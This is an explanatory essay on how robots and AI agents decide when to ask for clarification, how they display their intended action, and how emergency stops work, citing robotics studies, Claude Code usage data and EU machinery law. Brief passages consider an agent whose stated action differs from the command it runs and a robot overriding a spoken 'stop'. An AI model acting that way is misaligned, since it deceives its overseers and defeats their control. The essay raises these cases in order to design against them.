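Before passing the school bus in Austin, the Waymo asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. It was right to ask, even though the worker gave the wrong answer. A robot that never asks will sometimes act on a bad guess, but nobody would want one that asked before every movement, so a robot needs a rule for deciding when a question is worth the interruption.

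### What a question is worth

MIGU, the system that combines pointing with words, has such a rule. Lu and colleagues have the robot compare the value of acting on its most likely target straight away with the value of asking one yes-or-no question first. The value of acting is the robot's belief in that target, *b*(best), times the reward for success, *R*:

*V*(act) = *b*(best) × *R*

To value a question, the program considers both possible answers, works out how sure the robot would be after each one, and subtracts the question's cost, *C*:

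*V*(ask) = P(yes) × *b*(best | yes) × *R* + P(no) × *b*(best | no) × *R* − *C*

Asking a question carries a penalty for the person's effort and the delay. The program builds its questions from attributes such as colour, size and position, and skips any the person has already mentioned. If the best question is worth more than acting, the robot asks it.

In one demonstration, a person wanted one of several bottles, and the two leading candidates had probabilities of 0.54 and 0.41. MIGU keeps the smallest group of candidates whose probabilities add up to at least 90%. These two add up to 95%, so it drops the rest and rescales their probabilities to 0.57 and 0.43. If a success is worth 1, acting on the best guess is worth 0.57 on average. Asking a question that separates the two bottles would identify the right one, so it is worth 1 minus the penalty for asking. The robot should ask if that penalty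 is less than 0.43. Lu and colleagues don't give the penalty they used, but the robot did ask.

When there are many candidates, one yes-or-no question may not help much, because it can raise the chance of success by at most the probability of the second most likely candidate. Suppose one jar has a probability of 50% and ten others have 5% each. The best question would add only about five percentage points. If the penalty for asking were 0.2, the robot would skip the question and reach for the first jar, with a roughly even chance of being wrong. MIGU allows only one question, to keep the interaction quick, and its rule has no option to decline the task.

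In the humanoid trials described earlier, planning success was 83.3% without the question and 91.7% with it. That difference is only two correct plans out of 24 and could easily be due to chance.

### What a mistake costs

MIGU's rule gives a wrong action a value of zero, the same as doing nothing. This is reasonable when the robot fetches the wrong bottle of water, but not when it pours boiling water into the wrong cup while someone is holding it.

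Suppose a robot is 88% sure what a person means. A success scores 1, and asking a question subtracts 0.2 but always reveals what the person means. If a mistake scores 0, acting has an expected score of 0.88 and asking has a score of 0.80, so the robot should act. If a mistake scores −5, the expected score for acting falls to 0.88 − 0.12 × 5 = 0.28, and the robot should ask.

More generally, if a mistake costs *L*, acting is better only when the robot's confidence *p* satisfies

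*p* > 1 − *C* / (1 + *L*)

If the penalty for asking a question is 0.2, the confidence threshold for acting without asking is 80% when a mistake has no penalty, 97% when the penalty is 5 and 99.8% when it is 100. A robot that is 95% sure should fetch the honey without asking but check before handing someone a knife. These thresholds protect people only if the robot's confidence is calibrated.

Discarding unlikely meanings, as MIGU does, would also become dangerous if mistakes were serious. Suppose a robot carrying a hot pan sees an open palm and assigns a 92% probability to "hand it to me" and 8% to "stop". Because the first meaning alone exceeds 90%, MIGU would drop "stop" and treat "hand it to me" as certain. If a mistake carries a penalty of 5, acting has an expected value of 0.52, well below the 0.80 for asking. A safer program would discard a meaning only if its probability multiplied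 by the penalty for ignoring it were small.

Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, builds the costs into the decision and adds the option to refuse. A language model assesses whether an instruction is clear, ambiguous, impossible for the robot or unsafe, and the program picks the action with the lowest expected cost from this table:

| Action | Clear | Ambiguous | Impossible | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
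| Execute | 0 | 5 | 3 | 20 |
| Ask | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Refuse | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an instruction has a 90% chance of being clear. If the other 10% is the chance that it is ambiguous, the expected penalty is 0.5 for executing it and 0.9 for asking, so the robot executes it. If the other 10% is the chance that it is unsafe, the expected penalty is 2.0 for executing it and 1.1 for asking, so the robot asks. When an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot executes it only if the chance that it is clear is above 18/19, or about 94.7%. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a penalty of 2 because the person may insist and persuade the robot to carry it out.

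In November 2026, Derner tested this check on written instructions with three small models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. On household instructions, its average cost was 0.28, compared with 0.57 to 0.83 for a direct prompt, a prompt that stated the costs, and an agent without the check. The system executed none of the 142 unsafe test instructions.

The main difficulty was getting a usable confidence estimate from the model. Derner asked each model to classify an instruction ten times and counted the votes, but the votes were often unanimous, so they were a poor guide to how sure the model should be. With two of the six model set-ups, a version that used only the votes never executed a clear instruction. Adding the model's separate ratings of ambiguity, impossibility and risk fixed this. The full method needs eleven model responses per decision, which may be too slow for a robot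 that is already moving.

Someone has to choose the numbers in the table, because they express preferences rather than measurements. This helps oversight, because an owner or investigator can read the table and dispute the numbers, and changing them doesn't require retraining. If the owner raises the penalty for an unsafe execution from 20 to 100, the robot will ask more often but won't refuse more often.

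### Looking again or waiting

A robot can sometimes resolve its doubt without interrupting anyone. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, simulated a robot arm that dropped objects because its grip was weak, the object was heavy or the surface was slippery. A simple classifier could identify the cause 99% of the time from the robot's force sensors, but no classifier did better than 55% from camera images. The robot should check those sensors before asking a person, who may not have seen the cause either.

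They also allowed for wrong answers. In their model, a correct repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The simulated person answers correctly 80% of the time, unhelpfully 15% and wrongly 5%. If the robot's diagnosis has a probability *p* of being right, the expected costs are:

Act: 11 − 10*p*

Ask: 6 − 1.5*p*

The robot should ask when *p* is below about 59%. At 40%, the expected loss is 7.0 for acting and 5.4 for asking, while at 80% it is 3.0 for acting and 4.8 for asking. If a question added 1 to the loss, the threshold would rise to 82%, and if it added 10, the robot should never ask.

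In tests of six open vision-language models, how often the models asked questions hardly depended on the penalty for asking, even when it quadrupled. In a separate diagnosis task, moving the option "cannot be determined" from the end of the list to the beginning cut its use from 78–100% to 0–6% in three of the six combinations of model and failure type tested. These models were small, with 7 to 16 billion parameters, so larger ones may do better. But the results are a good reason to compute the decision outside the model, from its measured accuracy, instead of relying on the model to assess its own uncertainty.

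Waiting can also provide evidence. Suppose that, while the person's arm is still moving, there is a 60% chance they mean one jar and a 40% chance they mean another. With the earlier values and no penalty for mistakes, acting is worth 0.60 and asking 0.80. Suppose also that waiting a second reduces the value by 0.02 and has a 50% chance of showing which jar the person means. Waiting, then asking only if still unsure, is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.80 − 0.02 = 0.88, more than acting or asking immediately.

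A robot that asks also has to decide what to do if nobody replies. Before a risky action, it should keep waiting, because the person may not have heard the question. If stopping is dangerous, for example when the robot is holding a pan over a flame, it should move to a safe position before asking.

### Setting a success rate in advance

A designer may find it easier to say how often the robot must be right than to put a number on every mistake. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an influential system that lets the designer set this success rate. A language model suggests four possible next steps, the program adds "an option not listed here", and the model gives each of the five a confidence score. The program then makes a shortlist. If the shortlist has only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose.

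KnowNo makes the shortlist using *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that can give a guarantee even when the model's confidence scores are poor. It needs a set of past requests for which someone has recorded the right option. Suppose there are nine, and the model gave the right option these scores, from highest to lowest:

0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.30, 0.10

To have the right option on the shortlist 80% of the time, the designer adds one to the number of requests and multiplies by the target, which gives (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8. The eighth-highest score, 0.30, is the threshold, so every option that scores at least 0.30 goes on the shortlist.

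This works because a new request of the same kind, ranked with the nine old ones, is equally likely to land in any of the ten places. It has an 80% chance of landing in the top eight, in which case its correct option scores at least 0.30.

In an example from Ren and colleagues, a person tells a robot to "place the bowl in the microwave" when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model scored the plastic bowl 0.48 and the metal one 0.40, both would pass the threshold and the robot would ask which to use. If the scores were 0.75 and 0.15, the robot would put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking.

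The 80% is an average over all the sets of nine requests the designer might have collected. With only nine requests, there is about a one-in-eight chance that the true rate is below 65%. Ren and colleagues used 400 examples and made the threshold strict enough that the chance of missing their target was 1%. Labelling the examples took from 1.5 to 4 hours.

In a test where a robot arm sorted toy food over several steps, the target success rate was 75%. The robot planned correctly in 76% of trials, compared with 41% without help, but it asked for help at least once in 92% of trials. A designer can set the success rate with this method, but the number of questions then depends on how good the model is. When Ren and colleagues switched to GPT-3.5 in a kitchen task, the system still met its target but asked for help 86% of the time instead of 67%.

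The guarantee covers the choice of plan, not its execution. In the kitchen, the robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. The guarantee also holds only if the robot correctly identifies the objects in front of it, people answer its questions faithfully, and new requests resemble the ones used for calibration. It would not apply, for example, to a robot calibrated in an office kitchen and then used in a nursery.

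Conformal prediction's biggest weakness for safety is that it treats all mistakes alike. A robot could meet an 85% target even if every failure put metal in a microwave. Derner makes a similar objection and prefers calibrated probabilities because a designer can combine them with any table that rates how bad each outcome is. MIGU's 90% cut-off was set without calibration data, so it lacks even conformal prediction's limited guarantee.

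### An unclear request or an incapable robot

KnowNo's questions help only if the robot can do what the person chooses. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) separates unclear requests from requests the robot can't carry out. The robot generates ten possible movements and uses a learned model to predict what its camera would see after each one. A VLM describes the predicted outcomes in words, and another VLM compares them with the instruction. The options include "none of the above".

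Conformal prediction produces a shortlist of movements the person may have meant. If the list contains one movement, the robot carries it out. If it contains several options, the robot asks the person what they meant. If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks the person to take over and correct its movement, then learns from the correction.

The VLM tended to be overconfident. In one example, a person says "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole", and all ten movements put it in the right-hand hole. A VLM prompted directly will usually approve these movements, although the person may be left-handed. Yuan and colleagues instead have the VLM list the possible meanings with their probabilities, then judge the movements under each meaning. The possibility that the person is left-handed then counts in favour of "none of the above".

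Yuan and colleagues calibrated their system with 80 pairs of scenes and instructions, aiming for 85% coverage. In tests with 20 ambiguous instructions per task, asking for clarification raised the success rate by 15% compared with an earlier system that used an uncalibrated VLM. In a task with a cup and two bins, people had to intervene for 6% of the robot's steps when the system asked for help, compared with 10% when they decided for themselves when to step in. But the comparison counts each spoken question as a single step, so it understates the work of answering questions.

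Separating the two problems also makes the robot easier to direct. If it says only that it is unsure, a person will probably repeat the instruction more slowly, which won't help if the robot can't reach the left-hand hole.

### Asking questions people can answer

MIGU's rule assumes that the person always answers correctly. In the example with 88% confidence and a mistake cost of 5, asking was worth 0.80 and acting 0.28. If the person answered correctly only 95% of the time, asking would be worth 0.50, which is still better than acting. At 90%, it would be worth 0.20, and the robot would do better to act on its own guess. Because the wording of a question can affect how often people answer correctly, it can also determine whether the question is worth asking.

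Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions*, look for questions that are informative and easy. Their program calculates how much each visible attribute would narrow down the candidates. If four books are all different colours, but two are large and two are small, asking about colour gives two bits of information and asking about size gives one, so the program asks about colour.

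When several attributes are equally informative, the robot asks about the one people find easiest to remember. To identify these attributes, Terashima and colleagues showed 1,200 people pictures of everyday objects, then had them rank the attributes from memory. Printed text and colour usually came near the top, while material and size were near the bottom. Size may therefore be a poor attribute to ask about, even though a robot can measure it precisely.

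In an online test, the program's questions led to the right object 88.5% of the time. A vision-language model (VLM) that wrote its own questions reached 79.4%, and one told to choose a single attribute reached 73.7%. For a shelf of books, the VLM's own question noted that there were several, mentioned one by title, and then asked which to bring. The program asked whether the person wanted the red, orange or white one.

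The test was easier than a real conversation. It excluded objects that the VLM had failed to detect, used scenes where one good question was enough, and let people look at the picture while they answered. Someone calling from another room may not remember what colour the book is. The robot should then offer "I don't know" as an answer, because the person's guess could make the robot confident about the wrong book.

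### How often AI agents ask

An AI agent without a body has the same choice when a user refers to "the old draft" and there are three. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) tested how often language models ask in such cases. A person described puzzle pieces, and a model that could see 24 similar pieces had to place the right ones. The models were GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, both from 2025, and GPT-5.5. All three predate GPT-6 Astra.

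The models seldom asked for clarification. When they received the puzzle as images, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7%, and GPT-5.5, the most recent of the three, on 6.2%. GPT-5 targeted its questions fairly well, asking on 22.3% of the turns where the model in the original recordings had chosen the wrong piece, compared with 11.1% where it had chosen the right one.

The models' stated uncertainty rose when an instruction was vague, but hardly changed when the researchers added pieces that looked like the target. Yet these look-alikes raised the error rate from 19% to 50% in one comparison. A model often moved most of the probability to a single wrong piece instead of spreading it over the similar ones, so a system that used those probabilities to decide whether to act would go ahead with the wrong piece.

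The probability that GPT-4.1 gave to the words of its own choice was even less reliable, averaging 97% when only 53% of the choices were right. In the earlier example, where the penalty for a mistake is 5, 97% confidence is just enough to act without asking, so the model would have acted on choices that were wrong almost half the time.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses 500,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, from late 2025 and early 2026. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. According to Cosmic, a software company, Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, while people interrupted it in 7.1%.

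Asking more on harder tasks is a good sign, but Anthropic acknowledges that it doesn't mean the agent asks at the right moments. The agent stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches, which accounted for 35% of stops. Only 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons. They also don't measure how often the agent guessed when it should have asked.

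### When people stop reading the questions

Every extra question takes time and can make people pay less attention to the next one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this *approval fatigue*. By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before it ran commands or changed files, and people gradually stopped looking closely at what they were approving.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to run commands. Most of those commands may have been harmless, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers and replaced one request in each session with an obviously dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

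An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic has since made it the default for most users. Anthropic sells the product and had a reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers also had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. Even so, human approval can't be the main protection against harmful actions if it fails more than four times in five when the danger is obvious. The automatic check isn't enough on its own either, because it missed about one command in nine.

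Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans may contain more to disagree with, but people probably also read them more carefully because there are fewer of them and each describes the whole job. A household robot could similarly ask once how to clear the table instead of asking about every plate.

Asking too few questions is also risky, and some performance measures encourage it. *PACT* (2026) scores a robot by dividing its accuracy by one plus the number of questions it asks per step. A robot that never asks and is right 80% of the time scores 0.80. One that asks a question every five steps and is right 95% of the time scores 0.95 / 1.2 = 0.79. The robot that never asks gets the higher score, although it makes four times as many mistakes. The measure might be acceptable for a robot that passes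 someone cutlery, but it would be a bad way to choose one that hands out medicine.

*Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that people ask for clarification when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they could achieve if they knew everything. In the example with 88% confidence and a penalty of 5 for a mistake, the expected loss from acting is 0.12 × 6 = 0.72, far more than the 0.2 lost by asking. With no penalty for a mistake, the expected loss is only 0.12, so a sensible assistant would act without asking.

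Each question a robot asks tires people and leaves them less attention for later ones, so designers should set a higher threshold for asking. The robot would then ask less about things that people can easily undo, such as which mug to use, and save its questions for the stove and the medicine cabinet. The wording of a question also affects how much thought people give it. They can say "yes" to "Shall I turn on the burner?" without looking up, but to answer "Which burner, left or right?" they have to think about where the pan is.

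## Showing the person what the robot has understood

A robot can help a person catch its mistakes without asking a question. If someone says "bring me that one" and the robot turns its head towards the jam before reaching for it, the person can say "no, the honey". If the robot gives no sign of its choice, the person can't correct it until the jam arrives. Some mistakes stay hidden even after the robot has finished, for example if it packs the wrong jar in a lunch box and closes the lid.

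In the earlier example with a vase, honey and jam, the robot was 70% confident that the person wanted the honey. Suppose it showed its choice before fetching a jar, and the person noticed and corrected four out of five mistakes. It would then bring the right jar 94% of the time, and the person would have to speak up for only about a quarter of requests, whereas a clarifying question needs an answer every time. But the robot would be treating silence as agreement, when the person might just be busy with the toaster. As with an unanswered question, it should wait for a "yes" before doing anything risky.

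### Leonardo and the three buttons

In *Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork*, Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues (2005) tested how much it helps when people can see what a robot has understood. They recruited 21 people on campus who had never interacted with their robot, Leonardo, an expressive humanoid that could not speak. Leonardo ran without a hidden operator, so its mistakes were real. Its cameras sometimes missed a pointing gesture, and its speech recogniser sometimes misheard. Each person used speech and pointing to teach Leonardo the names of three coloured buttons, checked that it knew them, and had it turn them all on.

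In one version, Leonardo looked at whatever the person pointed at, followed their face with its eyes, and shrugged with a puzzled expression when it didn't understand. In the other, it stared straight ahead except just before it pressed or pointed to a button, and it nodded or shook its head only to answer a direct question.

Breazeal and colleagues call the extra signals implicit. The gaze fits that description, but the shrug is closer to an explicit message because it was meant to tell the person about a problem. The experiment therefore supports showing the robot's state more strongly than it supports any particular kind of signal.

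They analysed video of 18 people, nine for each version, after discarding two sessions in which the robot malfunctioned and one in which the participant lost track of the task.

| Errors in the session | Average time with the extra signals | Average time without them |
|---|---|---|
| None or one | 64 s | 82 s |
| Two to four | 119 s | 184 s |
| More than four | 118 s | 401 s |
| All sessions | 101 s | 175 s |

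The paper also gives an average of three errors with the signals and six without. The average of six probably leaves out sessions that had no errors. The times in the table imply that only one or two of the nine people without the signals had more than four errors, and the worst session had 11, so the average for all nine can't have been much above four. The signals may therefore have prevented fewer errors than the two averages suggest.

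The stronger result is that people recovered from errors faster. In sessions with at least one error, the task took an average of 107 seconds with the signals and 246 seconds without them. Breazeal and colleagues did not test these differences for statistical significance, and the 401-second figure comes from one or two people, so the size of the benefit is uncertain.

The videos do show how the signals helped. People kept pointing until Leonardo looked at the right button, then lowered their arm when it looked back at them. If they pointed at the blue button but Leonardo kept looking at the red one, they quickly pointed at the red one and taught Leonardo the red button's name instead. Without these signals, people didn't notice that Leonardo had missed a gesture until they asked it to do something with the button, and by then it was harder to work out what had gone wrong.

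In a questionnaire, people who saw the extra signals found Leonardo easier to understand, although the difference was significant only in a one-sided test. They did not rate the interaction as more effective.

A false signal can be worse than none. In one session, Leonardo nodded by accident after the person named a button. The person took this to mean the robot had learned the name, and needed longer than usual to discover that it hadn't.

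### Ways to show a choice

The simplest display is for the robot to repeat the command, but "bringing you that one" would show only that it had heard the words. To reveal a mistake in grounding, it has to name the object it has chosen, as in "bringing you the jam". Speech reaches people who are looking elsewhere, but *Mirror Skin* (Wagmann, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that noise can drown it out and that it can be ambiguous. For example, "the small jar" doesn't identify which jar the robot has chosen if there are three small ones.

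A robot can look or point at the object, which is quick and needs no shared vocabulary. But a person watching may misjudge which object the robot is indicating, as happens with human pointing. If the jars are 10 cm apart, the robot will probably have to bring its hand close to one before the person can tell which one it is indicating.

Lights are cheap and easy to see from a distance, but they can convey only a few meanings. A strip with four colours and two flashing patterns could give eight signals, enough to identify one of eight jars, but the user would have to memorise which signal meant which jar. Lights are more useful for showing simple states such as "working" or "faulty".

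A projector can put a spot of light on the jar, which leaves little doubt about which one the robot has chosen. Wagmann and colleagues point out that this depends on the lighting and on nothing blocking the beam. An augmented-reality headset can draw the robot's whole planned path, but only the wearer sees it. A screen can show a photograph with boxes around the chosen jar and the robot's second choice, but the person has to look away from the robot to read it.

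### Making the movement readable

A robot can also move in a way that reveals its goal early. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a movement *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can quickly and correctly infer it. A movement is *predictable* if an observer who knows the goal would expect it. The two can conflict, because the straight path that people expect may pass close to several objects before it becomes clear which one the robot is heading for.

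Their score for the legibility of a path ξ that lasts *T* seconds is

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(*G* | ξ₀→ₜ) *f*(*t*) d*t* / ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

Both integrals run from 0 to *T*. *G* is the robot's true goal, and P(*G* | ξ₀→ₜ) is the probability an observer would assign to *G* after seeing the path up to time *t*. The weight *f*(*t*) is larger at earlier times, for example *T* − *t*, so a path scores well if it makes the goal clear early. This is intent inference with the roles reversed, since the person now estimates the robot's goal from its movement.

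Suppose a robot reaches for one of two neighbouring jars along a straight path, and an observer's belief that it is reaching for the intended jar is 50%, 60%, 80% and 100% at four successive moments. The path's score is the weighted average of these beliefs, which is 0.64 with weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. If the robot swings its arm out to the side, away from the other jar, the beliefs might be 70%, 90%, 95% and 100%, and the score would be 0.84.

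The wider swing takes longer and needs more free space, which a crowded kitchen may not have. The robot also needs to know where the observer is standing and have a good model of how they interpret movement. Even a legible path can't be read until the robot starts moving, which is fine when the object is a jar of jam but less acceptable when it is a pan of hot oil.

### What people understood in recent tests

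*Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways for a wheeled robot to communicate: with only a strip of lights on its base, or with a small humanoid robot riding on top that spoke, turned its head and gestured. To announce a left turn, for example, yellow light swept along the strip, while the humanoid looked left, pointed left and said "Turning left." The researchers showed videos to 97 people online and the real robot to 139 visitors at a Munich museum, where an operator triggered the messages. Participants chose each message's meaning from a list.

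Across both settings, 77% recognised the turn from the humanoid and 33% from the lights. The figures for a request for attention were 85% and 39%, and for an error 91% and 77%. Schreiter and colleagues conclude that lights are equally effective for simple states such as errors, although the difference for errors was significant in their own test. Their advice still seems sensible. They recommend using lights for the robot's status and combining speech with gestures to show what it is about to do.

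The lights appeared to do better when an obstacle blocked the robot. With the lights, 77% of people chose "error", compared with 54% for the humanoid with speech and 28% for the humanoid without speech. But the talking humanoid asked people to clear the way, so it was also reasonable to answer that it was trying to get their attention.

The average share of correct answers fell from 65% online to 35% in the museum, with the largest drop for the lights. The setting may not explain the whole drop, since the two groups were different people and the online viewers could replay the videos. Even so, a developer who had tested the signals only on video would have been far too confident in them. The museum visitors also had nothing else to do, and a sound marked the start of each message, so someone busy chopping onions would probably miss more.

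Wagmann and colleagues tested a more exact display in virtual reality. Their simulated humanoid signalled that it was about to touch a person's arm or hand, or invited the person to touch its own. The part of the robot involved showed a live picture of the matching part of the person's body, and a small portrait showed which of the two should move. For comparison, the robot also signalled with gestures and gaze alone. Twelve people each judged 72 of these signals as quickly as they could.

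| What the robot did | Correct answers | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Stood still and used the display | 96.9% | 2.3 s |
| Moved and used the display | 94.1% | 2.9 s |
| Used gesture and gaze only | 81.9% | 5.1 s |

People had to wait while the robot gestured, and when it reached for them they found it hard to tell whether it was reaching for, for example, the forearm or the upper arm. Adding movement to the display made them slower and no more accurate. The display has only been built in simulation, and the participants were aged 22 to 31 and practised with each signal first. But the result supports showing the choice while the robot is still.

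It also gives a rough idea of how early the display has to appear. If a person takes 2.3 seconds to read it and one second to say "no, the other one", and the software takes half a second to process the words, almost four seconds pass before the robot can react. A hand moving at half a metre per second would cover about 1.9 metres in that time, so a robot that showed its choice as it set off would usually be holding the jar before the correction took effect. The robot should therefore pause after showing a risky choice, or start slowly, and allow extra time for people who read more slowly than average.

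### An exact display for a loose command

A person can give a loose command more safely if the robot shows a precise version of it. *A Multimodal Interface for Real-Time Soldier-Robot Teaming* (Barber, Howard and Walter, 2016) describes a tablet that does this for a soldier directing a wheeled robot outdoors. The soldier speaks or makes arm signals while wearing a sensor glove, closing a fist to begin a signal and opening it to finish. The tablet shows the current command, a map, live video and the robot's status. The robot can also reply aloud, so the soldier doesn't have to keep looking down.

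The software turns the speech or signal into text, discards anything it recognises with too little confidence, and converts the rest into a structured message that the robot can carry out. For "navigate quickly to the front of the traffic barrel near the building", the message has to specify the object, the position relative to it and how to drive. A person can check each of these more easily than they can judge whether the robot has understood a whole sentence.

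Processing took a median of 0.57 seconds and at most about 1.7 seconds, nearly all of it spent interpreting language. The software produced a correct message for all 56 test commands, but these followed set patterns and were much tidier than ordinary speech. Although the glove could recognise pointing, the system did not yet use pointing to identify objects.

Barber and colleagues measured speed but did not test whether soldiers noticed a wrong command on the tablet. The words on the tablet could also look right when the robot had chosen the wrong target. If two barrels stood near the building, the soldier would need the map to mark the one the robot had chosen. A log should also keep the original signals, because this software passes on only the speech when speech and gesture mean the same thing.

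### When the display and the movement come apart

In the soldier's interface, the command is a separate message, so the tablet can show exactly what the robot receives. A vision-language-action model has no such message. A developer could add a screen that reads "picking up the honey", but the text might come from another model, or from a part of the same model that has little influence on the arm.

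A screen that repeats the person's instruction may not show what the robot will do. In Cui's stove test, the robot almost never turned the stove on when told to switch on the hot plate, so a screen reading "switching on the hot plate" would have matched the instruction but rarely the robot's action.

Checking the display carefully can't prevent errors that occur when the robot acts on a different object from the one it shows. If a robot reaches for the object on its screen 90% of the time, it will still reach for the wrong object one time in ten, even if the person corrects every wrong choice on the screen. The display may also make the person less watchful, since they have just approved the right object.

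One remedy is for the program to draw a box around the chosen jar, show the person that image, and pass the same image to the model once they accept it. Yanagida and colleagues' robot succeeded every time when users marked an unfamiliar target, which suggests that this can work well. The model can still ignore the box, though. A developer can check for this by moving the box to another jar, leaving everything else unchanged, and seeing whether the arm goes to that jar.

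Another remedy is to show the planned movement itself. This is more faithful, but there is little to show if the model produces only its next few actions. For example, ten actions at ten per second cover one second, less than half the time people needed to read Wagmann and colleagues' display. A separate program could also compare the arm's path with the displayed target and halt the robot if they diverged, provided the stop signal works.

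AI agents without bodies have the same problem when they describe their own actions. An agent might write "I'll delete the old draft" and then run a command that deletes the whole folder. The interface should show the file names from the command, not from the agent's description.

### What European law will require

From January 2027, some machines sold in Europe will have to communicate what they plan to do. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council on Machinery* (2023) includes this among its health and safety requirements, in Annex III, point 1.1.6(g), which covers machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, the manufacturer must adapt such a machine to respond to people appropriately and to communicate its planned actions to operators in a comprehensible way,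 "such as what it is going to do and why".

The same point mentions words, gestures, facial expressions and body movement. These are most naturally read as examples of how the machine may respond to people. On that reading, manufacturers would not have to build robots that recognise a wave or a frown.

The requirement is fairly weak as a safeguard. It is one of several ergonomic principles for reducing operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It doesn't specify how early the machine must communicate or how many people must understand it, and it doesn't expressly require the stated reason to be what actually produced the action. "Operators" includes people who install, clean, repair or move the machine, but not someone who walks past.

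Other parts of Annex III may matter more. If one control device can trigger several actions, the machine must clearly display the action and, where necessary, have the person confirm it. Where a control device's effect involves a hazard, only a deliberate action may trigger it. If a camera that reads gestures counts as a control device, which is debatable, this rule would prohibit a robot from starting a dangerous movement in response to a glance. Annex III also requires a machine to give a warning before it starts if neither the operator nor the control system can make sure that nobody is in the danger zone. People must then have time to get clear or prevent the machine from starting.

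The regulation doesn't cover the risks of ordinary cars on public roads, so it would not have applied to the robotaxi failures described earlier. It also excludes many household appliances, including some with Wi-Fi, so whether it covers a kitchen robot may depend on whether the robot counts as one of these appliances.

The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. Some accounts give 14 January, the date in the original text before the European Union's *Corrigendum to Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* changed it. In July 2026, the European Union adopted an amendment that kept this date but changed how the rules on high-risk AI apply to machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that manufacturers will find the main technical requirements in the machinery rules instead of the separate AI Act. The European Commission has to add these requirements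 to Annex III, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. They should include the AI Act's requirements on human oversight, which could strengthen the duty to communicate planned actions.

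## Keeping a stop signal that works

Showing someone that a robot is about to pick up the wrong pan is of little use if they can't stop the robot. Factories usually use a large red button for this. A robot that listens and watches could also stop when someone shouts or raises a palm, even from across the room. But a microphone can miss a shout, and a robot that works out what people probably want could hear "stop" and conclude that the person wants it to continue.

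### What an emergency stop has to do

The main international standard for emergency stops is ISO 13850, *Safety of machinery* (2015). It requires a stop that a person can trigger with a single action, at any time and in any operating mode. The stop must override everything else the machine is doing without disabling other protections, such as fire suppression. It lasts until someone deliberately resets it, and the reset must not restart the machine.

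The standard also requires that people be able to use the stop without first considering its effects. Someone who sees a hand near a blade shouldn't have to work out whether stopping will drop a load on somebody else. The designer has to work that out in advance, because the machine must stop without creating new hazards. Under ISO 13850, the emergency stop supplements guards and other safeguards, so a manufacturer can't justify a dangerous robot by adding a stop button.

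The electrical standard IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories:

| Category | What happens | Suitable as an emergency stop |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | Yes |
| 1 | The machine stops under control, then the power goes off | Yes |
| 2 | The machine stops under control and the power stays on | No |

The designer chooses between stop categories 0 and 1 by assessing the risks. Category 2 suits an ordinary pause. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, the industrial robot standard, has separate requirements for emergency, protective and normal stops. A person has to trigger an emergency stop, whereas a sensor typically triggers a protective stop, for example when someone walks through a light beam into the robot's work area.

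A recognised word or gesture probably can't count as an emergency stop. ISO 13850 defines an emergency stop device as "manually actuated", and describes an actuator as the part of a device to which a person applies a manual action. The 2006 edition gives push-buttons, ropes, bars, handles and foot pedals as examples. Speaking a word isn't a manual action, and raising a palm is one only in a loose sense, since the hand never touches a control.

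An emergency stop also has to be available all the time, but a microphone may not pick up a shout over a blender, and an open cupboard door can hide a palm from a camera. A manufacturer can add a spoken stop but should provide a button as well. The EU's 2006 Machinery Directive requires at least one emergency stop device on most machinery (European Commission, 2015). ISO 13850 has been under periodic review since October 2025, so its definition of an emergency stop could change.

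### When cutting the power is dangerous

Cutting the power makes most factory arms safe, because they are bolted down and their brakes hold them still. But a walking robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its balance. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* warns that a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, would make such a robot fall, and that the fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. A 70 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor could release about 600 joules as it fell, roughly as much as a 60 kg sack dropped from one metre, and it might land on the person who pressed the button.

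A category 1 stop avoids this if the robot can finish its step, crouch and then cut the power. But crouching depends on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed. The designer needs a fallback, such as cutting the power anyway if the robot hasn't started to lower itself within a second. People would also have to stay out of reach of a fall, at least 1.7 m away from a robot 1.7 m tall, which is impractical in most kitchens. A wheeled base that stays upright without power is much easier to stop safely.

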